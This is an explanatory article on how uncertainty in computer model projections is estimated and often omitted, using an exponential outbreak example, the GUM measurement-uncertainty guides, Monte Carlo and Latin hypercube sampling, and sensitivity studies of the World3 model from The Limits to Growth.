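# Uncertainty in computer model projections: how it is estimated and why it is often left out

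## What a model projection is and where its uncertainty comes from

A simulation model is a computer program that calculates how a system changes over time. The modeller supplies equations, parameters (the numbers used in the equations) and starting values (a description of the system at the start), and the program calculates forward from there. Climate scientists, epidemiologists, demographers and engineers use such programs mainly where they cannot experiment on the real system. One run of the program usually produces a curve, such as temperature up to 2100 or hospital admissions over the next six weeks. Many authors publish only the curve. Others draw a shaded range around it, called an uncertainty band, to show how far reality may lie from the curve. At a single point, this range is called an error bar.

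*Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Outputs* (O'Hagan, 2004) treats a computer model as a mathematical function, y = f(x), which always gives the same outputs y for the same inputs x. This includes programs that draw random numbers, if the seed (the number that starts the random sequence) counts as an input. A user can be uncertain whether the values of x are right and whether f represents the real system correctly. The output doesn't show either uncertainty, no matter how many digits the program prints.

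### Projections, forecasts and measurements

A measurement concerns something that already exists. A nurse can count the patients in a ward several times, and the scatter among the counts gives some idea of the error. A modeller cannot do this for a future day. Running the program again with the same inputs gives the same number, which is no evidence that the number is accurate. Measurement error still affects a projection through the inputs, and the equations may enlarge or shrink it.

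A projection is a model's estimate of what will happen if stated assumptions hold. In a forecast, the author also expects those assumptions to hold. Runge, Shea and colleagues (2024) explain in *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* that a projection can include the probability of each outcome under certain conditions, but usually not the probability of the conditions themselves. They add that modellers can turn projections into a forecast by choosing sets of conditions that together cover the important unknowns and weighting each set by its likelihood.

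Not everyone uses these terms the same way. According to the Joint Research Centre's *Climate projection*, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, reserves "projection" for results that depend on assumed emissions. But about 28% of the climate scientists surveyed in Bray (2013), *“Prediction” or “Projection”?*, instead tied the word to probable outcomes, as did 29% in a 2008 survey by Bray and Hans von Storch. *Redefining pandemic preparedness* reports that British pandemic modellers use "projection" more narrowly, for an extrapolation with present conditions held constant, and call it a "scenario" once the conditions change.

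In the discussion under Bray's article, the climatologist Roger Pielke Sr. objected that a projection is just a "what if" prediction, which modellers can test once the assumed conditions have occurred. Von Storch defended the IPCC's distinction between possible and probable outcomes. Pielke's point about testing holds whether one says "projection" or "prediction". When a projection misses, wrong assumptions may be to blame, but modellers can check by rerunning the model with the conditions that did occur. If the rerun also misses, something other than those assumptions is at fault.

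### An outbreak of 100 cases

Suppose that a health department has counted 100 cases of a disease and expects the number to grow by the same proportion every day. Its model is a single equation:

C(t) = 100·exp(rt)

Here C(t) is the number of cases after t days and r is the growth rate. The estimate of r from recent data is 0.10 per day, which means cases double about once a week. Its standard deviation, a measure of how far the true rate typically lies from the estimate, is 0.02. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, r has roughly a two-in-three chance of lying between 0.08 and 0.12.

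With the best estimate of r, rt equals 6 on day 60, exp(6) is about 403, and the model gives about 40,300 cases. The department could publish that curve alone, but it would not show that r is uncertain.

In *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice*, Brouwer, Eisenberg and colleagues (2025) recommend a simple equation like the one in this example to American health departments for the early weeks of an outbreak, written with a doubling time in place of r. They tried it on COVID-19 data from Michigan and advise against using it more than two weeks ahead once local spread is under way, because real conditions change so quickly. The example projects sixty days ahead, well past that limit, which makes the sources of error easier to see.

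### Sources of uncertainty

Parameter uncertainty means not knowing the right values of the numbers a model takes as inputs. A growth rate of 0.08 gives 12,200 cases on day 60, and a rate of 0.12 gives 133,900. Collecting more data would narrow the range for the growth rate, but some parameters can't be determined from case counts, however many cases are counted. Brouwer and colleagues explain that the share of infections that are reported is one of these, because nobody observes unreported infections. They take a range of 5% to 50% for this share from outside information.

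The starting count may also be wrong (initial-condition uncertainty). If the outbreak began with 120 cases instead of 100, the model gives 48,400 on day 60, so the starting count and the projection are both 20% higher. In other systems, especially the atmosphere, a small initial error can grow until it dominates the result. If the department wants to project infections rather than reported cases, its 100 reported cases could represent anywhere from 200 to 2,000 infections on day 0, if between 5% and 50% of infections are reported.

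Structural uncertainty is about whether the equation has the right form and includes the processes that matter. Exponential growth has no limit, so in a town of 30,000 people the curve passes the whole population just after day 57. An equation in which growth slows as people become immune could fit the first weeks equally well and then fall below the exponential curve. Trying other values of r does not fix the problem, because every value gives a curve that rises forever. Statisticians use the term model discrepancy for the gap between model and reality that remains even at the best parameter values. Gugole, Coffeng and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification and sensitivity analysis of COVID-19 exit strategies*, point out that changing a model's inputs cannot expose structural error. Modellers need to compare the model with independent observations or other models.

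A scenario is a set of assumed outside conditions, such as policies or emissions. Suppose the city closes its schools on day 30 and r falls to 0.05. The model then gives about 9,000 cases on day 60 instead of 40,300. Whether the city will close its schools is a political matter that can't be determined from the case counts. Runge and colleagues note that a national vaccine recommendation is a choice for the agency that issues it but an unknown for a hospital that has to plan around it. Natural changes can also make a scenario obsolete. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub, which gathers projections from many research teams, had to abandon sets of assumptions when new variants of the virus appeared. *Informing pandemic response in the face of uncertainty* reports that the Hub's projections were useful for an average of 22 weeks before such a change.

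Even if the department had the right equation, rate, count and policy, its projection would still be uncertain, because who infects whom depends on chance. A stochastic model represents this chance with random draws, so runs with different seeds give different results. In the simplest random version of the outbreak, each case produces new cases at an average rate of 0.10 per day and nobody recovers. The number of cases on day 60 then has a standard deviation of about 4,000 across runs, or 10% of the average. If the outbreak starts from a single case, the standard deviation is about as large as the average.

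Many texts call chance variation aleatoric and lack of knowledge epistemic. The US National Research Council's *Assessing the Reliability of Complex Models* (2012) shows why the difference matters with the example of a stockpile in which every weapon has a 10% probability of failing. If random manufacturing faults are the cause, about a tenth of the weapons fail. If the 10% is instead the chance that the science behind the design is wrong, either all of them work or none does. Likewise, in the outbreak, luck partly averages out over 100 initial cases, but a wrong growth rate affects every case in the same direction.

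Numerical error arises because computers usually solve equations approximately, in steps. A program that adds 10% to the outbreak once a day reaches only 30,400 cases on day 60, a quarter below the exact answer to the same equation with the same r. With ten steps a day it reaches 39,200. The error is easy to measure here because the equation has an exact solution, which most large models lack. The National Research Council identifies unsuitable algorithms, steps or grids that are too coarse, and programming mistakes as separate sources of error, and says that such mistakes "are the rule, not the exception" in complex programs. Modellers can test for coarseness by repeating a run with finer steps, if they have enough computing time. Thorough checking of the code can sometimes make numerical error small enough to ignore.

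Other authors name and divide the sources of uncertainty differently. Gugole and colleagues use the term "intrinsic" uncertainty for the effect of chance, which *Uncertainty assessment of spatial dynamic microsimulations* (2025) calls "Monte Carlo" uncertainty. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) separately lists measurement error in the data that modellers use to set their parameters. In the outbreak example, the 0.02 already includes that error.

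### What a band includes

An uncertainty band can cover any subset of these sources. Suppose the department trusts its growth rate and doubts only the starting count, which it takes to be 100 with a standard deviation of 10. On day 60 this gives a standard deviation of about 4,000 cases. Chance alone, with a starting count of exactly 100, also gives about 4,000. The two bands look the same, but better counting would shrink only the first. Neither covers the uncertainty in r, which matters far more than both.

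*Communicating uncertainty in epidemic models* (McCabe, Kont and colleagues, 2021) shows the effect with a fuller model of COVID-19. The model simulated daily deaths over a year in three sets of ten runs. The first set varied the parameters without randomness, the second included randomness but kept the parameters fixed, and the third varied the parameters and included randomness. Results varied much more in the third set than in either of the others. A reader who saw only one of the narrower sets could not tell what it left out.

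Leaving out a source of uncertainty can be reasonable. Gugole and colleagues list parameter, intrinsic, structural and initial-condition uncertainty in their model of the Dutch epidemic, and analyse the first two. They leave out initial conditions because their results, such as the peak number of patients in intensive care, do not depend on when the peak comes. Omitting structural uncertainty is harder to defend on those grounds, since a missing route of transmission could well change the height of the peak. This omission is also common. According to the National Research Council, the usual practice is to carry uncertain inputs through the model and give "substantially less attention" to other sources of uncertainty.

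Even the National Research Council's own teaching example leaves out some sources of uncertainty. In it, experimenters drop a bowling ball from a tower 60 metres high, time the falls, and use the times to estimate the strength of gravity, which they pretend to know only as somewhere between 8 and 12 metres per second squared. A model then predicts the fall time from 100 metres, with a 95% interval. The interval allows for timing errors and the remaining doubt about gravity, but not for numerical error or model discrepancy, such as the error from ignoring air resistance. That error hardly matters for a bowling ball, but it would for a basketball, and an interval calculated the same way would still leave it out.

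The Michigan projections of Brouwer and colleagues are a real example of this omission. Using data from the six weeks before April 5, 2021, the researchers projected a median of 14,200 reported cases four weeks later, with a 95% range of 4,600 to 30,700. That range covers outcomes from explosive growth to decline, but they calculated it on the assumption that transmission would not change. The cases the state later reported matched a scenario in which transmission fell by 45%. Brouwer and colleagues say that their range excludes such changes, and they recommend showing other scenarios beside the main one.

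### Kinds of interval

Even when two authors include the same sources of uncertainty, one may draw a band of one standard deviation on each side of the curve and the other a band of two. If the errors follow a bell curve, the first band should contain the true value about 68% of the time and the second about 95%. Readers can't tell which kind they are looking at unless the band is labelled.

A 95% confidence interval is a range for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the growth rate. If the 0.02 comes from the data alone, the interval for r runs from about 0.06 to 0.14. The 95% means that if the department could collect fresh data many times and recalculate the interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A 95% credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart, is a range that has a 95% probability of containing the quantity, given the data, the model and what the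 analyst assumed beforehand.

A prediction interval is a range for a result that someone will later observe, here the number of cases on day 60, so it has to include chance. If the department learned that r was exactly 0.10, its confidence interval for the average course of the outbreak would shrink to a single value, 40,300. The 95% prediction interval would still run from roughly 32,000 to 48,000 under the simple random version of the model, and any errors in counting the cases would widen it. This is normally the interval that matters for decisions about hospital beds.

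Many published bands instead show the spread of a set of model runs, called an ensemble. The modeller varies the parameters, starting values or model between runs, sorts the results for each day and shades the middle 95%. The band's meaning depends on how the modeller chose the inputs. In one of their Michigan examples, Brouwer and colleagues varied the fitted parameters by 25% either way and remarked that noisier data may call for a larger range. Varying the parameters by 10% would have given a narrower band from the same data. They label the ranges from their runs "credible" in some places and "confidence" in others. "Quantiles of the runs", a term close to the one in their methods section, would be more accurate.

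The number of runs also causes confusion. O'Hagan notes that any estimate from random sampling has a standard error, which falls as the sample grows. In the random version of the outbreak, single runs have a standard deviation of 4,000 cases, but the average of 100 runs has a standard error of 400, and the average of 10,000 runs has a standard error of 40. An author who draws the standard error as the band can therefore narrow it by running the program more times, even though the outbreak remains just as unpredictable. The band shows how precisely the author knows the program's average output.

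Shading each day separately also hides the shape of individual runs. McCabe and colleagues compared two policies for limiting demand for intensive care: restrictions on fixed dates, and restrictions that began when patient numbers reached a threshold. The median curves were very similar, but with 1,500 beds available, 50% of runs exceeded capacity under fixed dates and 70% under the threshold policy. Taking the median day by day combines epidemics that peak at different times into a low, broad curve.

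The practical test of these intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. Intervals labelled 95% should contain about 95% of outcomes, whatever method produced them.

Two more runs of the outbreak model, at 0.08 and 0.12, would give the department a crude band in seconds. Brouwer and colleagues consider even a rough best and worst case "extremely helpful" to decision makers. Yet *The use of multiple models within an organisation* says that the sources of uncertainty are "largely ignored" in practice because they are so complex to address, and that some form of scenario analysis is used instead. *Key questions for modelling COVID-19 exit strategies* also mentions pressure from policymakers and journalists, who generally prefer a single best guess. A reader of a projected curve therefore needs to ask how the modellers obtained the band or, if there is none, why they left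 it out.

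## Measurement uncertainty carried through an equation

Laboratory scientists dealt with uncertain inputs long before computer models existed. They often have to calculate a quantity from other measurements because they cannot measure it directly, and each measurement brings some error into the result. Their standard method estimates the total uncertainty from the uncertainty of each input and how much the result changes when that input changes slightly. This works well for most laboratory measurements, but for the outbreak it gives a range that includes negative numbers of cases.

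### From error theory to an international guide

The method grew out of astronomy and land surveying in the early nineteenth century, when observers had to reconcile many slightly different readings of the same angle. Carl Friedrich Gauss, who worked in both fields, published a rule in the 1820s for calculating the error in a quantity derived from several observations. Later practitioners distinguished random errors, which vary from one reading to the next and shrink when readings are averaged, from systematic errors, such as those of a badly calibrated scale, which repeat in every reading.

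National laboratories still had no agreed way of stating uncertainty in 1977, when the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority on measurement, asked for one. Its bureau sent a questionnaire to 32 laboratories, and almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a common procedure, though they did not agree on which. Experts from 11 laboratories agreed on an outline in 1980, and by 1993 seven international organisations had turned it into the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement*, or GUM. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) now maintains the GUM, and the corrected edition, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), describes this history.

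The GUM classifies uncertainties by how scientists evaluate them, rather than as random or systematic, because the same error can be random in one use of a result and systematic in another. For example, when a laboratory calibrates a weight, random error in the calibration becomes a systematic error for everyone who later uses the weight.

A Type A evaluation uses repeated readings. In an example from the GUM, 20 readings of a temperature have a standard deviation of 1.49 °C. Dividing by the square root of 20 gives 0.33 °C, the standard uncertainty of their average. A Type B evaluation uses other knowledge, such as calibration certificates, handbooks or experience. If a manufacturer states only that an error lies within ±a, the scientist can treat every value in that range as equally likely, which gives a standard deviation of a/√3.

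JCGM considers that a Type B evaluation, which relies on informed judgement, can be as reliable as a Type A evaluation based on repeated readings. Even with ten readings, the estimated standard deviation is itself uncertain by about 24%. In the outbreak, the growth rate needs a Type A evaluation and the share of infections that are reported needs a Type B evaluation. Treating every share from 5% to 50% as equally likely gives a standard deviation of 13 percentage points.

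### The propagation law

Suppose a formula f gives the result y from inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, each with a standard uncertainty u(xᵢ). The law of propagation of uncertainty is:

u(y)² = Σᵢ (∂f/∂xᵢ)² u(xᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ<ⱼ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(∂f/∂xⱼ) ρᵢⱼ u(xᵢ) u(xⱼ)

The partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ is how fast the result changes when the input xᵢ changes and the others stay fixed. The first sum adds the squared contributions of the inputs. The second accounts for correlation between them. The coefficient ρᵢⱼ ranges from −1 to 1 and measures how far the errors in two inputs tend to go together. When the inputs are independent, ρᵢⱼ is zero and the second sum disappears.

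JCGM gives the example of a digital voltmeter whose repeated readings average 0.928571 volts, with a Type A uncertainty of 12 microvolts (millionths of a volt). The manufacturer states that the meter is accurate to within 14 millionths of the reading plus 2 millionths of its 1-volt range, or 15 microvolts. Dividing by √3 gives a Type B uncertainty of 8.7 microvolts. The voltage is the average reading plus a correction for the meter, so both slopes equal 1, and the combined uncertainty is √(12² + 8.7²), or 15 microvolts.

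The slopes matter more in other formulas. A resistor with voltage V across it and resistance R turns power into heat at a rate of V²/R. Because the voltage is squared, a 1% uncertainty in V contributes 2% to the uncertainty in the power, and a 1% uncertainty in R contributes 1%. The total is √(2² + 1²), or about 2.2%.

Leaving out the correlation term can make an uncertainty far too small. In another example from the GUM, a laboratory calibrates ten resistors of 1,000 ohms against the same standard, which is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. If the ten errors were independent, they would partly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of 0.32 ohms in the total resistance. But any error in the standard affects all ten in the same direction, so the correct uncertainty is 1 ohm.

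### The law applied to the outbreak

The outbreak formula is C(t) = 100·exp(rt), where the daily growth rate r is 0.10 with a standard uncertainty of 0.02. Its slope with respect to r is t times C. On day 60 the projection is about 40,300 cases, so the slope is 60 × 40,300, or about 2.4 million. Under the linear approximation used by the law of propagation of uncertainty, each 0.01 added to the growth rate therefore adds about 24,200 cases. Multiplying the slope by 0.02 gives a standard deviation of about 48,400 cases, which is 60 × 0.02 = 120% of the projection. The 95% range, about two standard deviations each way, runs from about −54,500 to 135,000 cases.

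The law also makes it easy to compare inputs. A standard deviation of 10 in the starting count contributes 4,000 cases, which raises the total uncertainty only from 48,400 to 48,600 if the two errors are independent. They may not be, because the department could have estimated both numbers from the same case reports. Even a perfect positive correlation would raise the total uncertainty only to 52,400.

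The negative bound appears because the law replaces the curve with a straight line that touches it at r = 0.10. The curve flattens as the growth rate falls and never reaches zero, but the line keeps the same slope and crosses zero at r = 0.083, where the formula still gives 14,800 cases.

A simple test would have shown the department that the straight-line approximation was inaccurate. The test is in GUM-6, a later part of the GUM on measurement models, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) reissued as *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020). The user moves each input up and down by one standard uncertainty and compares the results of the formula with those of the approximation. With a growth rate of 0.12, the formula gives 133,900 cases and the approximation gives 88,800. With a rate of 0.08, the formula gives 12,200 and the approximation gives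 −8,100.

The law works much better over shorter periods. On day 5 it gives a 95% range of 133 to 197 cases, close to the 136 to 201 obtained by putting the ends of the range for r into the formula. From day 26 onwards, the law's lower bound is negative.

The GUM includes extra terms for formulas that curve strongly, but here they make the range worse. They raise the standard deviation on day 60 to about 86,000, so the usual symmetric range runs from −128,000 to 209,000. Part of the problem is that a symmetric range cannot show that possible case numbers extend much further above 40,300 than below it.

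### Random sampling in place of derivatives

Supplement 1 to the GUM (JCGM, 2008) describes a Monte Carlo method, which needs no slopes. The scientist describes each input by a probability distribution, such as a bell curve. A computer then draws a random value for each input, puts the values through the formula and stores the result. After perhaps a million repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the range, which is lopsided if the results are lopsided. If two inputs are correlated, the computer draws their values jointly.

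JCGM demonstrates the difference with the calibration of a microwave power meter. The quantity being estimated is the sum of two squares, X₁² + X₂², so it cannot be negative. In one case the best estimate of both inputs is zero, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.005. The slope of the equation with respect to each input is then zero, so the ordinary law gives an uncertainty of exactly zero. With the extra terms it gives a 95% range from −98 to 98 millionths, the negative half of which is impossible. Random sampling gives 0 to 150 millionths, in agreement with the exact solution.

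When the estimate of X₁ is 0.05 instead, the two methods nearly agree. The law gives a range of 1,520 to 3,480 millionths, and sampling gives 1,590 to 3,543. JCGM warns that someone who tested software based on the law only with inputs this large would find no problem, and might then trust its results for inputs near zero.

Sampling would also remove the negative bound from the outbreak projection, but it uses the same equation. JCGM divides the evaluation of uncertainty into three stages: choosing the equation and the input distributions, carrying the distributions through the equation, and summarising the result. Random sampling improves the last two stages, but the scientist is still responsible for the first. If the outbreak were in the town of 30,000 people, the equation would, in about 60% of the draws, give more cases on day 60 than the town has inhabitants.

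Supplement 2, from 2011, extends both methods to formulas with several results. A projected curve is one example because it gives a value for each day. If the growth rate is too high, every later value will be too high as well.

### What a measurement has that a projection lacks

The propagation law makes four main assumptions: the formula is nearly linear, the errors are small, the formula is known, and there is a definite quantity to measure. The first two go together because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Neither holds for the outbreak on day 60, but sampling doesn't require them. Sampling still requires the other two, which distinguish a measurement from a projection.

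JCGM limits the GUM mainly to well-defined quantities with "an essentially unique value". The length of a steel bar to the nearest micrometre, for example, is well defined only at a stated temperature. The department can define its quantity just as carefully, as the number of reported cases on day 60, but the quantity has no value yet, and its value will depend on what people do in the meantime, perhaps in response to the projection. The calculation is still legitimate, because the GUM also covers quantities that change over time and the planning of experiments with purely hypothetical data. But the range for day 60, like any projection, depends on its assumptions.

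In the GUM, a known formula is one that describes the measurement as accurately as the task requires. Laboratories can check this by measuring a reference material whose value is known, using a second method, or sending the same object to several laboratories and comparing the results. If the differences are larger than the stated uncertainties, something is missing from the formula or the uncertainties, and the scientists have to revise them. The department can test its equation against past outbreaks, but it can't test it on the current outbreak until its cases occur.

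Projections also go beyond the data by definition. GUM-6 advises against using a measurement model outside its validated range, especially if the model is only a curve fitted to data. It gives the example of a chemical calibration based on five points. A straight line and two polynomials fitted to those points did badly on two further samples outside the range, while an equation derived from the chemistry did well. This supports using theory in projections, provided the theory still holds outside the range. Exponential growth also has a theoretical basis in how infections multiply, but that basis fails once many people are immune or change their behaviour.

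Finally, the GUM's measures of uncertainty do not account for mistakes in recording or analysing data. JCGM expects a proper review to catch the large ones. That expectation is reasonable for a one-line formula, but less so for a large simulation program.

### Doubt about the measurement model

In the GUM, JCGM counts doubt about the measurement equation as a source of uncertainty and tells users to add inputs when the data show that the equation leaves something out. But the stated uncertainty cannot include an effect that nobody has recognised.

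GUM-6 gives an example from weighing mass standards. A steel kilogram is bulkier than a platinum-iridium one, so its centre of gravity sits slightly higher, where gravity is slightly weaker. A laboratory that ignores this makes an error of about 3 micrograms. The error is of the same order as the standard uncertainty of the whole measurement, but it would not show up in the calculated uncertainty.

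Since 2017, JCGM has used the name GUM for its whole series of guides, and the International Bureau of Weights and Measures now lists JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* as "The legacy GUM". The newer GUM-6 covers the choice of equation at more length. It advises users to examine the choice if it could shift the result noticeably compared with the stated uncertainty, but says that often the main thing is "simply an awareness of the issue and its possible repercussions".

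For statistical models, GUM-6 also recommends treating doubt about the model as another contribution to the total uncertainty. One way is to use several models and average their results. In its example, four statistical methods estimate the copper content of the same wholemeal flour at between 3.21 and 3.39 micrograms per gram, with standard uncertainties from 0.14 to 0.19. The weighted average is 3.25, with an uncertainty of 0.17. The four estimates all come from the same measurements; if they were independent, the uncertainty would fall to 0.08. Averaging accounts only for differences among these methods, so an error common to all of them would remain.

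Scientists can also allow for effects that they understand too poorly to correct. In a test for pesticide residue in food, GUM-6 multiplies the result by a factor with a best estimate of 1, which leaves the result unchanged but adds uncertainty. That uncertainty is estimated from studies that tested the method. A model discrepancy term plays a similar role in a simulation model. The department could multiply its projection of 40,300 cases by such a factor, but to choose the factor's standard deviation it would need to know how far earlier projections of this kind were from the actual case counts.

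## The Limits to Growth and the sampling of parameters, from 1972

World3 is a simulation model of the world's population and economy from 1900 to 2100. A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology built it for the Club of Rome, an international group of businessmen, academics and civil servants, and presented the results in *The Limits to Growth* (1972). The book plots its projections as single lines, without ranges. Critics soon objected that small changes in the model's inputs could produce very different projections. Random sampling can show how much such changes matter, because it works for a program with hundreds of inputs just as it does for a laboratory formula. Yet nobody seems to have published a sampled range for World3 until 2019.

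### The standard run

World3 uses system dynamics, a method that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester developed for companies and cities. The model tracks stocks, such as people or factories, and the flows that increase or reduce them, such as births or investment. The size of a stock can in turn affect the flows, creating feedback loops. According to *Major Global Modeling Studies*, a 1982 review by the US Office of Technology Assessment, a team under Forrester's colleague Dennis Meadows built the model in less than two years with $250,000 from the Volkswagen Foundation.

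The model covers population, agriculture, industry, nonrenewable resources and pollution. The science writer Brian Hayes translated the program line by line for his American Scientist article *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012), and counted about 150 equations and more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. Some of these numbers were based on very little evidence. For example, the team had hardly any global data on how pollution affects life expectancy. They tried several curves, found that the choice did not change the model's general behaviour, and kept a best guess in which a tenfold increase in pollution has almost no effect and a hundredfold increase has a large one.

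The "standard run" assumes no great change in human values or in how the world economy works. Industry grows until it has used up so much of the world's resources that extracting the rest takes more and more capital. Investment then fails to keep up with the wear on existing factories, and industry collapses, along with the farming and services that depend on it. Population keeps rising for a while before a higher death rate brings it down. The graph shows eight quantities up to 2100 and has no numbers on its vertical axes.

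The team left the numbers out because they wanted readers to look only at "behaviour modes", such as steady growth, levelling off, oscillation or collapse. They compared the model to a ball thrown straight up. Anyone can predict that the ball will rise, slow down and fall, but calculating exactly when and where it will land requires precise information about the throw and the wind. In their view, the feedback loops determine the mode, and even rather large changes in the inputs usually affect only its timing or speed. By this reasoning, the lines did not need an uncertainty band because they were not meant to give values.

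But this reasoning assumes that the mode stays the same when the inputs change. That assumption needs to be tested, and the book supports it with a small number of runs. In one of them, the team doubled the resources and the system still collapsed, this time because of pollution. The book also goes beyond patterns and gives a date, stating that without major change, growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". The team justified this by saying that they had tried to choose the most optimistic value in every doubtful case. For resources, they assumed a supply that would last 250 years at 1970 rates of use. If all the doubtful choices really were optimistic, the date would be a kind of upper limit, but readers couldn't tell how reliable that limit was.

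*Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) concludes that the team presented an exploratory model as if it were predictive, and that critics attacked it on the same basis.

### Changing the inputs by 10%

Many of the critics' objections concerned the model's structure. World3 merges all raw materials into one resource and all pollutants into one variable, and it does not let technology replace resources that run out. Other objections concerned the inputs. Hayes wrote in American Scientist that the team had tried to determine the input values but had made no statistical analysis of the errors in them. Turner (2008), who compared World3 with later data, pointed out that the team did carry out detailed sensitivity tests and described many of them in a technical book in 1974. Readers of the 1972 book had to wait two years for the technical details. Hayes and Turner can both be right, because changing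 inputs by hand shows which ones matter but not how probable the different results are.

In 1976 P. Vermeulen and D. de Jongh published the test that critics cite most often. They changed each parameter by a small percentage to find the most influential ones, then changed several together by 10%. *Uncertainty analysis of the Limits to Growth model* (Heath, Stappenbelt and Ros, 2019) describes the best-known case. Starting in the simulated year 1975, Vermeulen and de Jongh raised the amount of capital needed for each unit of industrial output, raised the share of output that people consume instead of investing, and shortened the life of factories and machines. With these three changes, the model no longer projected a collapse in population.

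All three changes slow the growth of industry, so resources last longer. They affect the whole model because the other sectors all follow the growth and decline of the capital and resource sector, as Thissen found in *Investigations into the World3 Model* (1978). Vermeulen and de Jongh wrote that their changes averted the collapse. Two years later, de Jongh wrote more carefully that the changes postponed it beyond 2100, when the simulation ends.

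This result contradicts the claim that only large changes can remove the collapse from the period shown. Two other critics, Austin and Cottler, argued in 1977 that the results of such a sensitive model are of "little practical interest". This conclusion is too strong, because the real world may be just as sensitive, and an insensitive model would then be wrong.

The test also doesn't show how likely such a combination of errors is. If 10% is one standard deviation for each of the three parameters and their errors are independent, all three would be wrong by at least that much in the direction that prevents a collapse in only about 0.4% of cases. Other combinations might also prevent a collapse before 2100, but there are too many to list by hand. A 10% error is also not equally plausible for every input, since it is large for a well-measured number and small for a guess. Jochaud Du Plessix,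 Fenet and Longaretti (2021), in *Analysing the validity and robustness of the iconic World 3 global model*, say that early studies, particularly Vermeulen and de Jongh's, reached some incorrect conclusions because they assessed the inputs too generically.

### How parameter sampling works

Parameter sampling is the Monte Carlo method laboratories use, applied to a simulation model instead of a formula. In the outbreak example, the health department first chooses two inputs to vary, the growth rate r and the starting count.

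Each input then needs a probability distribution, here a bell curve with the same standard deviation as before (0.02 for the growth rate and 10 for the starting count). For a large model, choosing the distributions is usually the hardest step. *Near-Term Emission Targets Need Immediate Attention in the USA* (2026) lists about 350 uncertain parameters in a model of the American energy system and treats all values within each range as equally likely. Where it found no published range, it assumes one, such as plus or minus 5%. This is practical, but it can give the parameters with the least evidence some of the narrowest ranges.

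The department also has to decide whether the inputs are correlated, because ignoring correlations can produce impossible combinations of values. According to *8 quick tips for data-model integration in ecology* (2025), a random draw may describe an ecosystem that could not exist.

After thousands of runs, the department sorts the results for day 60 and takes the middle 95% as its range. If only the growth rate varies, the range runs from about 3,800 to 424,000 cases. Its upper end is three times the 135,000 given by the propagation law. The median is 40,300, the same as in the run with the best estimate of r. But the mean is about 82,900, more than twice as high, because a growth rate 0.02 too high adds 93,600 cases, while one 0.02 too low removes only 28,200.

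The difference matters for budgets. If each case costs the department the same amount, its expected cost is the cost of 82,900 cases, although about 73% of the runs end with fewer. If the department budgeted from a single run at the best estimates, it would set aside less than half of that expected cost.

Varying the starting count as well as the growth rate hardly changes the range, which becomes 3,800 to 425,000 if the two inputs are independent. If they are perfectly positively correlated, the range widens to between 3,100 and 507,000, because a high starting count always comes with a high growth rate. If they are perfectly negatively correlated, it narrows to between 4,600 and 341,000.

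### The number of runs and Latin hypercube sampling

In the outbreak example, the results have a standard deviation of about 149,000 cases, so the mean of 100 runs has a standard error of 14,900. This error falls with the square root of the number of runs, so making it ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs. To estimate the mean to within 1%, the department would need about 32,000 runs.

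The ends of the range are harder to estimate than the middle, because few runs fall near them. With 100 runs, the estimate of the upper end depends on the two or three highest results. With 1,000 runs, this estimate is typically off by about 10%, and with 10,000 by about 3%.

With random sampling, the square-root rule holds for any number of inputs. The alternative, a grid that covers every combination, soon becomes impossible as inputs are added. Ten values for each of ten inputs would take 10 billion runs.

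Even 1,000 runs may be too many if each one takes hours. In 1979 Michael McKay, Richard Beckman and William Conover published a method that needs fewer runs, called Latin hypercube sampling. For N runs, the modeller cuts the distribution of each input into N slices of equal probability and draws one value from each slice. With four runs, the department would draw one growth rate below 0.0865, one between 0.0865 and 0.10, one between 0.10 and 0.1135, and one above that. It would do the same for the starting count and then pair the two sets of values at random. On a chart of growth rate against starting count, each row and each column of slices would contain exactly one run.

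This prevents the clusters and gaps that occur in random draws. When only the growth rate varies, 100 runs chosen this way estimate the mean number of cases with a standard error of about 6,100, instead of 14,900 with ordinary random sampling, which would need nearly 600 runs to do as well. The method helps most when the effects of the inputs simply add up, and less when the result depends on particular combinations, because it spreads out the values of each input but pairs them at random.

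### A million runs of World3

Heath and colleagues rewrote World3 in a modern programming language and ran it a million times. They found no earlier study that had done this. They took the standard deviation of each input from the data in the World3 team's technical book where they could. Where the data were too sparse, they set the standard deviation at 15 to 20% of the parameter's value if it was based on intuition or a single source, and at 5 to 10% if it had at least three sources. They call these percentages "essentially arbitrary", but they at least give wider distributions to inputs with less evidence.

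Heath and colleagues assumed that all parameters were independent. Many of World3's inputs, however, are tables, such as the one that relates services to industrial output. Drawing each entry in a table separately would have made its curve jagged, so they used one random number per table, which moved all the entries up or down together.

The range for population was wide. In 2030, the middle 90% of the runs spanned 3.76 billion people and the middle half spanned 1.5 billion. The standard deviation later peaked at about 1.5 billion, and the study's headline figure of 0.43 is that peak divided by the 1970 population. The same standard deviation is a little over 20% of the standard run's peak population of about 7 billion. Pollution was far more uncertain, with a standard deviation of up to 3.6 times its 1970 level.

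Both the mean and the median population in this range were well below the standard run, so anyone who took that single line as the central estimate would have been wrong even about what the model implied.

The shape of the curves varied much less. Heath and colleagues report that more than 95% of the runs had nearly identical shapes, and conclude that the model is sensitive to errors in its inputs but that its trends are stable. The similar shapes of the percentile lines, which they cite as part of their evidence, are weak support because percentile lines can hide the shapes of individual runs. Their plot of 100 individual runs is more convincing. Most of those runs follow a path like the standard run's, two rise slowly throughout without collapsing, and one stays low throughout.

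The study therefore supports the MIT team on the shape of the curves and the critics on the numbers. It also shows that an uncertainty band would have helped the team's case by showing readers which features of the graph to take seriously. The team could have produced one with far fewer than a million runs, since 100 random runs give the average population to within about 150 million at the widest spread. Defending the standard deviations would have been harder.

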